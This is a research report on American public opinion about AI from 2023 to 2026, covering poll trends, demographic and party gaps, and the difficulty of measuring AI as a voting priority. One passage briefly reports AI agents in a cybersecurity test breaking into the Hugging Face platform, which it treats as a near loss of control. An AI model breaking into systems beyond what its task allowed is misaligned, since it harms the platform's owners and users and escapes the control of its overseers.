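Chris Hanretty, Benjamin Lauderdale and Nick Vivyan developed a way to measure an issue's importance from people's choices instead of their ratings. They asked British voters for their own positions on 34 issues, then used a conjoint experiment to see which departures from those positions they were most willing to accept. An issue counts as important if people will give up a lot elsewhere to get their way on it. The method works even for issues that parties aren't arguing about. For example, British voters cared a good deal about the death penalty, which was not a live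 political question at the time. AI safety is in a similar position, so this method would be a much better way to measure its importance than another rating question.

Polling on data centers hints at what such a measure might change. When pollsters ask people what worries them about data centers, higher utility costs usually rank first. But Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling in which people's views of data centers were more closely related to how they expected life in their community to change. This is only a correlation, since people who already dislike data centers may expect them to be bad in every way. Still, it is a reason to doubt that lower electricity bills would satisfy as many opponents as their stated worries suggest.

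Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap between words and actions in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the fall of 2024 and offered them real Change.org petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they would sign one, and about 3% did. The polling company made the researchers put the link at the very end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures, but signing a petition is also far easier than abandoning a party.

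### How long the effects last, and what opponents can do

Blue Rose measured the message's effect within the same survey, soon after people had seen it. Voters usually have days or weeks to forget an advertisement before they vote.

Battiston and colleagues tested whether a politician's statement about AI and automation has a lasting effect on people's views. They gave some respondents an invented statement and gave others none. A pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. A follow-up of that size could have missed an effect of two or three points, and Trump was elected between the two surveys, but most of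 the original effect had evidently faded.

They also tested a balanced statement, which combined the hopeful and gloomy arguments and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, about two-fifths less than the pessimistic statement did. It also made people 3.5 points less willing to sign any petition, while the pessimistic statement had no clear effect on signing. This is discouraging for a movement that needs committed supporters, because a campaign in which voters hear both sides could leave them somewhat more favorable to regulation but less inclined to act on it.

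Hearing one politician give both sides differs from hearing two opponents attack each other. The New Republic interviewed a strategist who tests messages by first showing people a real advertisement from the other side. After a Trump advertisement on immigration, a reply that also focused on the border produced almost no movement. A message about AI that gains 1.9 points when people see it alone could do just as badly after an opponent's advertisement.

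How much opponents could weaken support for AI regulation would depend on the argument they used. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in which most preferred stricter regulation even when told that America could lose its lead over China as a result. An argument about jobs may be more effective against regulation. In the Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026), a poll of 1,017 registered voters compared nine arguments for data centers in pairs. The jobs argument won 65% of its pairings, while all three national security arguments lost more often than they won. These were arguments for data centers, and a promise of construction jobs doesn't address a voter's fear of losing control of AI. But it could win back a voter who opposed the local data center and was unsure about voting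 for her usual party.

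## How concern and priority changed from 2023 to 2026

Americans were no more worried about AI in general in June 2026 than they had been in the summer of 2023. Both times, 52% said its growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Worries about jobs, the environment and local data centers did grow, mostly after the start of 2025. Few pollsters have asked about the same list of issues, with AI on it, more than once, so it is much harder to tell whether AI became a higher priority for voters.

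### Why different polls can't be joined into a trend

Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI happen only once, so comparable long-run data is rare. Joining polls from different firms to fill the gaps can produce trends that never happened.

Polls in 2026 used different wording to ask whether AI might end humanity. YouGov (2026) asked in the spring how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, after asking earlier in the year about "a technology" doing so. Jain reported how many voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. In September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered two more polls, each with its own wording.

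| When in 2026 | What respondents said | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov | 41% |
| Around 1 April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 45% |
| Around 1 June | Human extinction from AI is likely | Jain | 27% |
| Mid-September | There is a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | The Express Tribune | About two-thirds |
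| Late September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% |

Differences between the questions probably account for most of the apparent collapse in fear of extinction in the spring and the near tripling by the fall. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as parents are about kidnapping, so more people will nearly always say they are "concerned" about a risk than call it "likely". Some real change may have happened between June and September, but this table can't show how much.

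Small changes in wording can matter too. The share of people concerned that "a technology" will end humanity was four points lower than the share concerned that AI will, though logically it should be at least as high because AI is a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also bring a particular danger to mind.

One pollster's results can also be hard to compare over time. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that many more adults use AI chatbots than in 2024, but some of the growth may come from changes to the survey. The earlier question named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, and Pew asked it only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots.

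### Worry about AI in general

Pew asks people whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by early August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew also reported 37% for 2021, but that question began with an explanation of what AI programs do, so the strictly comparable series starts in 2022.

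The flat average hides large movements in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each age group:

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
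| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among young people, the focus of Pew's write-up. It fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, but this drop has received much less attention. Middle-aged people are more likely to vote than people in their twenties, so concern among actual voters may have fallen slightly while the average for all adults held steady.

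Pew's question measures whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI, but not how strongly they feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and badly frightened by 2026 would have given the same answer both times. A flat trend therefore doesn't rule out that people who were already worried became more worried.

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race distinguishes degrees of concern. In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46% (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). The total fell to 43% in a YouGov poll of 1,989 adults that November, and to 36% in a survey that began in late November 2024, which MarketingProfs describes. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in April 2026.

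Concern about extinction seems to have fallen and then recovered. The later surveys had about 1,100 respondents each, so a difference of less than five or six points between two of them could easily be chance. The nine-point rise from late 2024 to April 2026 is probably real, though the last two points, gained since June 2025, could be chance.

Fear of extinction has grown by a quarter since 2024 but hasn't grown since 2023, so whether it has risen depends on the starting date. The "very concerned" share, which is probably closer to the share of people who might act, was 19% in April 2023 and 18% in April 2026.

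The 2023 figures are also hard to compare with the later ones because the question's position in the survey changed. In April 2023 it came third in a three-question poll, according to YouGov. In April 2026 it was the thirtieth published question about AI, and respondents had already considered harms such as deepfakes, surveillance and dangerous weapons. If the earlier questions made respondents gloomier, the true level of concern in 2026 may have been below the 2023 level.

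The surveys from late 2024 onward are more alike, and concern rose on several of their other questions too. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society went from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. Between March and June 2025, the shares who were "very concerned" about deepfakes, dependence on technology, weaker human creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five points. In April 2026, 46% expected a negative effect on society, and the share very concerned about each of the four issues was within a point of its June 2025 level.

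Such different worries all rose by the same amount, so the most likely explanations are that people became more negative about AI in general or that the sample was unusually pessimistic. A new sample nine months later gave almost the same answers, which makes an unusual sample less likely. The exception was the share with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, which rose from 43% to 50% between March and June but fell back to 45% by the following April.

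Pew found no such change, with 51% more concerned than excited in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. YouGov's panel is opt-in, which is a reason to give Pew more weight. But the two results are compatible if people who were already more concerned than excited became more pessimistic about the consequences. That seems a reasonable interpretation, although neither firm tested it.

### Jobs, the environment and data centers

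More people now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share who think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a larger increase in less time, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

The evidence is mixed on whether workers have become more worried about their own jobs. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. But in YouGov's polls, the share of workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI has hardly changed, at 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026.

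Gallup's results came out in September, so some of the increase it found may have happened after YouGov's April survey. The questions also differ, since an employer can cut a worker's hours without eliminating the job, or dismiss the worker and keep the position. On present evidence, Americans have become clearly more pessimistic about the job market and perhaps somewhat more worried about their own jobs.

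In another YouGov series, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026. Comparing any two of these readings alone would be misleading because it would miss the reversal.

In an AP-NORC poll of 3,424 adults in July 2026, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% in 2025 (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Democrats accounted for much of the increase, as the share of them who were this concerned rose from about half to about two-thirds. About four in ten Republicans were that concerned. Only about three in ten adults were as concerned about meat production or air travel.

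The clearest evidence of a change in opinion is about data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. Of the 1,320 people in the second survey, 1,241 had also taken part in the first, so researchers could check whether individuals had changed their minds. In most polls, which question a new sample each time, an apparent change may only mean that different people answered.

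Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Among people interviewed both times, it rose by an average of 12.5 points. Nearly all of the growth was in strong opposition, which went from 31% to 44%. Opposition rose among both Democrats and Republicans, and the Republican increase was about as large or larger.

The same people's views of AI in general changed little. The share expecting it to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Over these four months, the backlash against data centers grew substantially without a clear rise in general worry about AI, so neither is a good stand-in for the other.

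### What five events changed

The table gathers the repeated questions. A dash marks a missing reading.

| Question | Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 52% (Aug.) | 51% (Aug.) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% (Apr.), 43% (Nov.) | 36% (Dec.) | 37% (Mar.), 43% (June) | 45% (Apr.) |
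| Effects on society will be negative | YouGov | – | 34% (Dec.) | 40% (Mar.), 47% (June) | 46% (Apr.) |
| Workers concerned about their own job, hours or pay | YouGov | 35% (July) | 35% (Mar.), 34% (Aug.) | 35% (June) | 36% (Apr.) |
| Workers who worry technology will make their job obsolete | Saad | – | – | 20% | 27% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | – | 64% (Aug.) | – | 71% (June) |
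| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | – | – | 56% (Apr.) | 70% (Mar.) |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects | Ramakrishnan and Sanders | – | – | 41% | 53% (July) |
| AI's rank on the same list of national issues each year | None known | – | – | – | – |

To credit an event with a change, we need a reading shortly before it and another shortly after. The table rarely has both.

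**The extinction statement, May 2023.** Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It didn't cause a lasting rise in public concern. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction was at 46% in April, before the statement, and 43% in November. The statement may have caused a rise over the summer that was gone by November. The April poll isn't a perfect baseline, because it came soon after a widely reported open letter had called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Pew's 14-point jump between December 2022 and August 2023 is weaker evidence of an effect, because Pew's question is less closely related to extinction and ChatGPT became a household name during the same eight months.

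**The 2024 campaign.** Pew's mid-campaign reading in August was within a point of the previous year's, and so was YouGov's figure for workers' concern about their own jobs. YouGov found concern about extinction seven points lower just after the election than in November 2023. Perhaps people were paying more attention to other subjects. YouGov has no reading from the year in between, so we can't tell whether the fall happened during the campaign or before it. The change from short polls to longer surveys may also account for part of the fall.

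The 2025 fight over state AI laws probably doesn't explain the rise in concern that spring. The House of Representatives voted in May to block states from regulating AI, and the Senate removed the measure on 1 July, the day after YouGov's June survey ended. The fight overlapped with the rise, but the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society had already gone from 34% to 41% by April, before the House voted. A dispute about which level of government should write the rules is also unlikely to make people more worried about deepfakes or human creativity.

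Congress took up the idea again that fall. The following April, YouGov's measures of concern were about the same as they had been the previous June. In the April survey, 31% supported a federal block on state AI laws, 40% opposed it and 30% weren't sure, which suggests that much of the public had not followed the debate.

**The 2026 data center backlash** is the only one of the five with good survey data from before and after, which comes from the Annenberg surveys. The backlash moved opinion on data centers a great deal in four months, but it had no detectable effect on general pessimism about AI or on the desire for more regulation.

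**The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026.** OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was much closer to loss of control than anything in the other four episodes, so it should be a good test of whether a warning incident moves the public, but the polls were poorly timed to measure that. Pew finished its survey in June, before the break-in. AP-NORC's ran from 6 to 24 July and Annenberg's until 19 July, so neither gives a clean reading from before or after it.

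Polls in September found widespread worry about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov polled Americans from 18 to 21 September and published the results as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But The Express Tribune notes that the poll it covers followed a series of warnings from people in the AI industry. People who were more worried in September may have been reacting to those warnings, the break-in, the midterm campaign or all three.

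The most useful September result comes from a repeat of the question about the end of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If about three in ten adults are liberals and nobody else changed, the increase among liberals would add almost six points to the national figure. The comparison goes back three years, so it doesn't establish that the break-in caused the increase.

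In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to fear that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to fear this. This split matters more for elections than a change of a few points in the national average. Most liberals already vote for Democrats, so a rise in concern confined to them adds few people who might switch parties over AI.

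### The missing record of priority

None of these series measures whether AI moved up people's list of political issues. That would require a pollster to have offered the same list, including AI, since 2023. Navigator's earlier surveys had no result for AI, and the polls by Echelon Insights and The Argument each provide only one reading. Gallup's open-ended question has the right design, but very few respondents named technology in any month from January to July 2026. The best evidence that AI's priority increased at all is Blue Rose's finding that it was rising faster than any other issue, though from a low rank.

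Polls with different questions can still rule out a very large change. In May and June, 1% of voters picked AI as the top issue. In polls taken shortly before and after the November election, 1% to 3% named AI or data centers as the most important issue or the main influence on their vote. Those questions are too different to reveal a rise of one or two points. But if the break-in had made AI the top issue for 15% of voters, at least one of these polls would very likely have shown it.

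Pew's measure of concern about AI reached 52% in 2023, but after three years of majority concern, hardly anyone named AI as their top issue. Jain thinks it is too early to know how AI will affect politics, because people are still forming their opinions.

No sound study appears to have used Google searches or news coverage to make up for the shortage of polls tracking concern about AI risk over these years. Google's public search figures are relative to the busiest moment in the chosen period, so they don't show how many people searched. Someone who searches for "AI" may also just be looking for a chatbot. A study would have to separate searches about AI's dangers from other AI searches, then check that the searches about dangers rose and fell with people's answers about political priorities.

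In Annenberg's surveys, the share of respondents who had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the winter of 2026 and 76% in the summer. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points over the same months, so the rise doesn't seem to have depended on people hearing more about AI in general.

### A spike or a lasting rise

An event can draw attention to an issue for a few weeks without lastingly changing how much people care about it. Suppose 45% of adults are worried about AI in June, an accident pushes this to 60% in August, and it falls back to 46% by December. A pollster who asks every June would miss the spike. One who asks in June and September would correctly report a sharp rise, but it would not last into the following year. To show a lasting change, a pollster needs at least two readings after the event, some months apart and both above the old level.

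By that standard, the increase in Pew's series during 2023 lasted, since concern was still at 52% three years later. The YouGov increase of early 2025 lasted at least until April 2026. Jobs, the environment and data centers each have only one high reading, except that Pew's and Quinnipiac's separate findings on job losses support each other. The worry that polls found in September 2026 could be a spike or the start of a longer increase.

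Even a large increase in an issue's priority can fade, as it did for abortion among Democrats in PRRI's surveys after 2024. AI has never reached a comparable level of priority.

Polls taken since the midterms can't show whether the fall's worry about AI will last. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) repeated a question from earlier polls on 5 November, but two days after the election was too soon to tell how much worry would remain once the campaign advertisements stopped. The exit poll and Cygnal's post-election survey measured AI's influence on this one vote, and neither has an earlier result with the same wording for comparison. Their figures will be more useful in 2028 if the pollsters repeat the questions.

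## Which groups care most, and about which harms

Americans' leading fears about AI include lost jobs, fraud, misinformation and loss of privacy. Women worry more than men, Democrats more than Republicans, and people who never use AI more than people who use it often. But pollsters have published very little on which groups treat AI as a priority when they vote.

### Jobs, fraud, children and catastrophe

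YouGov ran the largest survey of these fears in late 2025 for Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The survey covered 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. The most common answers were job losses (64%), cognitive dependency, or relying on AI to think for them (56%), and misinformation (52%), according to Coinlive.

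Surveys with other lists of harms found other top concerns. *Rising Concerns Over AI Scams and Their Impact* (2026), a blog post, describes a JL Partners poll of over 3,000 people in which 37% put AI fraud among their top three concerns, more than chose any other. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, had 403 people consider 16 concerns one at a time. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most. Each survey listed different harms, so these results can't show whether Americans fear fraud more than unemployment.

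The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The table gives the share expecting a negative effect in seven of them. The figures for mental health and utility costs come from the February and March 2026 survey, and the rest come from the June and July survey.

| Area | All | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
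| Privacy and data security | 69% | 74% | 65% | 72% | 64% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 66% | 57% | 66% | 57% |
| Jobs | 58% | 66% | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 57% | 45% | 63% | 43% |
| Environment | 48% | 58% | 37% | 67% | 35% |
| Mental health | 48% | 52% | 46% | 53% | 41% |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 45% | 31% | 53% | 25% |

Privacy leads in every column. Utility costs rank surprisingly low, given that higher electricity bills are the most common worry when pollsters ask about data centers. Another 26% weren't sure what AI would do to their bills, and the center asked the question before most of the year's backlash. Still, many people who blame a data center for their bill don't seem to think of it as an effect of AI.

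None of the 13 areas concerned a catastrophe. A September AP-NORC poll came closer to that subject by asking how important various aims should be for the government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said so about promoting innovation.

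That puts human control level with jobs, but people could rate every aim highly. "Human control" is also vague, since it could mean stopping an AI system from seizing power or having a person check a loan decision.

Few people put catastrophe first when they have to choose. The best available figure comes from The Argument's poll, in which about 2% of voters both thought extinction was likely and put AI among their top two issues. This figure is rough because it leaves out voters who fear a disaster short of extinction and includes some who may have chosen AI because of jobs.

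Most people don't associate AI with catastrophe either. For *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the answer for 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including films like *The Terminator*.

Neuroscience News describes three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, in which people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Here too, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about the immediate harms.

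A campaign about extinction probably wouldn't drive away voters who worry about jobs, though it might not interest them much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for talking about nearer harms, such as lost employment and damage to mental health, to mobilize the public for regulation. That is likely to attract more people, but someone who joins over lost jobs may be satisfied by a retraining program, which would do nothing about loss of control over AI.

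### Sex, age, income and race

Two large surveys from early 2026 cover most demographic groups. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. Blue Rose Research asked 8,559 people in January whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development. The table shows the positive share minus the negative share, so a minus sign means pessimists outnumbered optimists.

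| Group | Gottfried and colleagues | Blue Rose Research |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | −24 | +3 |
| Women | −32 | −3 |
| Men | −14 | +10 |
| Youngest adults (under 30 or under 35) | −34 | +11 |
| 65 and over | −20 | −4 |
| Black | −20 | +14 |
| Hispanic | −18 | +9 |
| Asian | +6 | +12 |

The surveys differ by 27 points overall, and wording probably explains most of the gap. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, close to the result from Gottfried and colleagues. Someone can expect AI to develop impressively and still think it will be bad for society.

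Women were more negative than men in both surveys, by 18 points in one and 13 in the other. The Pew survey included more than 2,000 people of each sex, so chance can't explain a gap that size. Women were also more likely to say AI was advancing too fast (68% to 58%), and less likely to have heard a lot about it.

Pew found that young adults were the most pessimistic age group about AI, while Blue Rose found that they were the most optimistic. Annenberg also found more pessimism among the young, with 47% of people under 30 expecting AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Pew and Annenberg recruit their panels by random sampling, while Blue Rose used web panels, and young people who answer surveys on the web may be unusually keen on technology. The evidence that young adults are more pessimistic is therefore stronger.

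Older people, though, were slightly more likely than young adults to tell Pew in June that they were more concerned than excited about AI. They were also much more likely to say they didn't know what it would do to society (21%, compared with 8% of people under 30).

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about AI reducing jobs. But in Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 feared losing their own job or hours to AI, compared with 29% of those under 30. Someone in her forties who expects to lose her job seems more likely to act on that concern than a student who thinks the labor market looks bad, and she is also more likely to vote.

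Differences by education and income are smaller. Among white respondents in Blue Rose's survey, college graduates were net optimistic by two points, and people without a degree were net pessimistic by two. In the Pew survey, 40% of lower-income people expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 33% of upper-income people.

Asian Americans were the only racial group in that survey with more optimists than pessimists, at 30% to 24%. Their margin of error was 5.6 points, and the sample represented only English speakers. Black and Hispanic adults were less likely than white adults to expect harm, but more of them were unsure.

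### Parents, religion and AI use

We don't know whether parents care more than other people about chatbots that endanger children, because the large surveys don't report parents' results separately. Parents ought to be a natural constituency for rules on these chatbots, and such rules have plenty of support. In states run by Republicans, about four in five voters think technology companies should be held accountable for the harm they do to children, according to an Institute for Family Studies survey that CTech cites.

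Age is a crude proxy for being a parent. People aged 30 to 49 are the most likely to have children at home, and 60% of them expected AI to harm children's safety online, compared with 66% of people under 30 and 63% of people aged 50 to 64. These figures give no sign that parents are much more worried than other adults.

Differences by religion are even harder to establish. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) used religion only as a control when comparing people by how much they use AI. It reports that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for religion, party, age, gender, education, income and race.

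Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. A single survey can't separate the two explanations. Either way, heavy users shared some of the same concerns as non-users. 69% of heavy users expected harm to privacy, about the same as non-users, and 60% opposed a data center in their area, compared with 64% of non-users. Among heavy users, 63% also said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

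People who use AI more tend to worry less than others their age, but young adults use chatbots far more than older people and also expect more harm. A 25-year-old who uses AI every day is probably less worried than a 25-year-old who never does, but both may be more worried than their grandparents.

### Where the parties differ

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question.

| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
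|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated | CTech, January | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | AI Policy Institute, June | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| Somewhat or very concerned about AI's development | CTech, January | 75% | 64% | 11 |
| Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | 80% | 58% | 22 |
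| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Oppose a data center in their community | Lundry, November | 87% | 62% | 25 |

The January figures come from a Public First survey of 2,014 Americans for the *Financial Times*. The figures on the pace of development come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The gaps are small on general principles and much larger on questions where President Trump has taken a side. Ortutay and Sanders note that Trump resisted slowing AI down because he feared losing ground to China.

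In the exit poll that Lundry cites, 78% of independents opposed data centers, a share between those of the two parties. Other polls found less opposition but still a large party gap. In July, 53% of 2024 Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

Trump's most loyal supporters mostly reject a pause in AI development. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes CNBC's October poll, in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations. Another 27% wanted a pause, even though Trump had rejected one. MAGA supporters were less hostile to data centers than to a pause, with 29% supporting a data center within 10 miles of home and 40% opposing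 it.

The AI Policy Institute's question about a temporary ban allows a rough comparison between the parties. Respondents could choose only between a ban and no regulation, so the measured support for a ban is probably too high, but the gap between the parties should be less distorted. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans preferred a ban.

### Whether AI is becoming partisan

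In the July survey by Daniller and colleagues, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, far more than on any other subject. Labow reports a September poll in which 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* also found the parties almost level, at 23% for Democrats and 25% for Republicans.

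Navigator sees "a large opportunity" in this, and it may be one. But people may answer "neither" because they have studied both parties' positions and disliked them, or because they couldn't describe either position. The second group is probably larger, and a party can't count on winning them over with an AI policy they may never hear about.

Partisan divisions are much sharper when a question names politicians. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight subjects. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats said better and 68% of Republicans said worse. Hardly any of them can have known what Harris would have done about AI, so most were presumably expressing their view of the two politicians. Still, AI had the largest share of all respondents who expected no difference between the two, at 24%, compared with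 7% on immigration.

Trump's ratings on AI look partisan too. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% approved of his handling of it and 67% disapproved. His overall rating in the July survey by Daniller and colleagues was almost the same, with 34% approving and 64% disapproving, so the AI figures may contain little information about views on AI.

Control of the White House also seems to affect how much people trust the government to regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to do so fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points, to 74%. The AI Policy Institute found something similar in June, when it told voters that the federal government was already working with companies to test advanced models before release. Republicans supported the testing by 65% to 18% and Democrats by 56%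 to 28%, although Democrats usually favor regulation more.

The parties therefore disagree more about who should be in charge of AI than about whether it is dangerous. Competition with China could make the issue more partisan. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to reduce that risk if it meant falling behind other countries, and Trump voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' fear of extinction had also grown by September, with liberals more fearful. However, Annenberg found that the party gap on whether the government had done too little did not widen between spring and summer, going from 24 points to 22.

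### Sorting the public into segments

A segmentation study sorts people into types by their combined answers to many questions. This could be more useful than comparing people by sex or age, because AI-risk voters may have little in common except their view of AI.

The studies published so far group people as consumers. YouGov's *How do Americans actually feel about AI?* divides the public into three segments based on attitudes, understanding and use, and classes 37% as AI optimists. The Harris Poll's AI Atlas, as described by Health Populi, surveyed 16,017 adults in eight countries and grouped them by how they behave with AI. These categories can help a company decide how to sell a chatbot, but they are of little use to a candidate, because a daily chatbot user may want strict safety laws and someone who has never used one may not care.

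A political segmentation study would need to ask people which limits on AI they want, how they rank AI against other issues, and which party they would have to abandon to vote on AI. The important segment would be people who rank AI highly and could realistically change their vote. No pollster seems to have published such a study.

### Why nobody can profile AI-first voters

No pollster appears to have published a profile of the people who name AI as their top issue, and an ordinary poll couldn't produce a reliable one. If 3% of 1,000 respondents choose AI, the profile is based on 30 people, and the margin of error is 98/√30, or about 18 points. If 18 of the 30 are women, the poll's estimate is 60%, but the true share could be from 42% to 78%, and weighting would widen that range.

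At 1%, which is what several polls found in 2026, there are ten people and the margin is about 31 points.

Careless answers make this worse. If 4% of the respondents in Echelon Insights' June poll had clicked at random, about 40 people would have been spread over 16 options, and two or three of them would have landed on AI. About ten people chose AI in that poll, so perhaps a quarter of the "AI voters" in any profile of them would have picked AI at random.

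Comparing the shares of women and men who name AI doesn't help much either. If 4% of 500 women and 2% of 500 men chose it, women would appear twice as likely to put AI first. But the margin of error on that two-point difference is also about two points, so a pollster couldn't reliably distinguish even a doubling from chance.

Worry is much easier to measure by group because so many people report it, but estimates for small groups can still be unreliable. Annenberg published results from the same spring interviews twice, with different rules for deciding who was an independent. The share of independents who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 72% under the first rule (115 people) and 61% under the second (162 people).

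A pollster would need about 384 AI-first voters to describe the group to within five percentage points. Finding that many would take 12,800 interviews if 3% of respondents name AI as their top issue, or 38,400 if 1% do. A survey the size of the AP Voter Poll, which has about 80,000 respondents, would be large enough if it listed AI among the issues and had respondents pick one. Pollsters could also combine a year of monthly surveys if the question stayed the same. Until someone does this, claims that AI-first voters are mostly young people, mostly parents or mostly technology workers are guesses.

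### What a cross-party group gains and loses

Worry about AI crosses party lines, which helps a potential voting bloc in general elections. If the bloc's members are spread across both parties, a candidate from either one could attract some of the other's usual voters, giving both parties a reason to compete for them. A Democrat with a strict AI policy would win few new votes from a bloc that already voted almost entirely for Democrats.

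A group has less influence in primaries when it is split between both parties. A group that could make up 8% of one party's voters makes up only 4% of each party's if it divides evenly. Where one party nearly always wins, its primary effectively decides the election, and a candidate would have less to fear from the divided group. Gun owners and opponents of abortion gained much of their influence by becoming hard to ignore within a single party.

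Voters in a cross-party group also can't use party labels to choose a candidate. An AI-risk voter has to find out each candidate's position and then, half the time, vote against her own party. Because the parties' average positions on AI safety are so close, the candidates may differ little on the issue.

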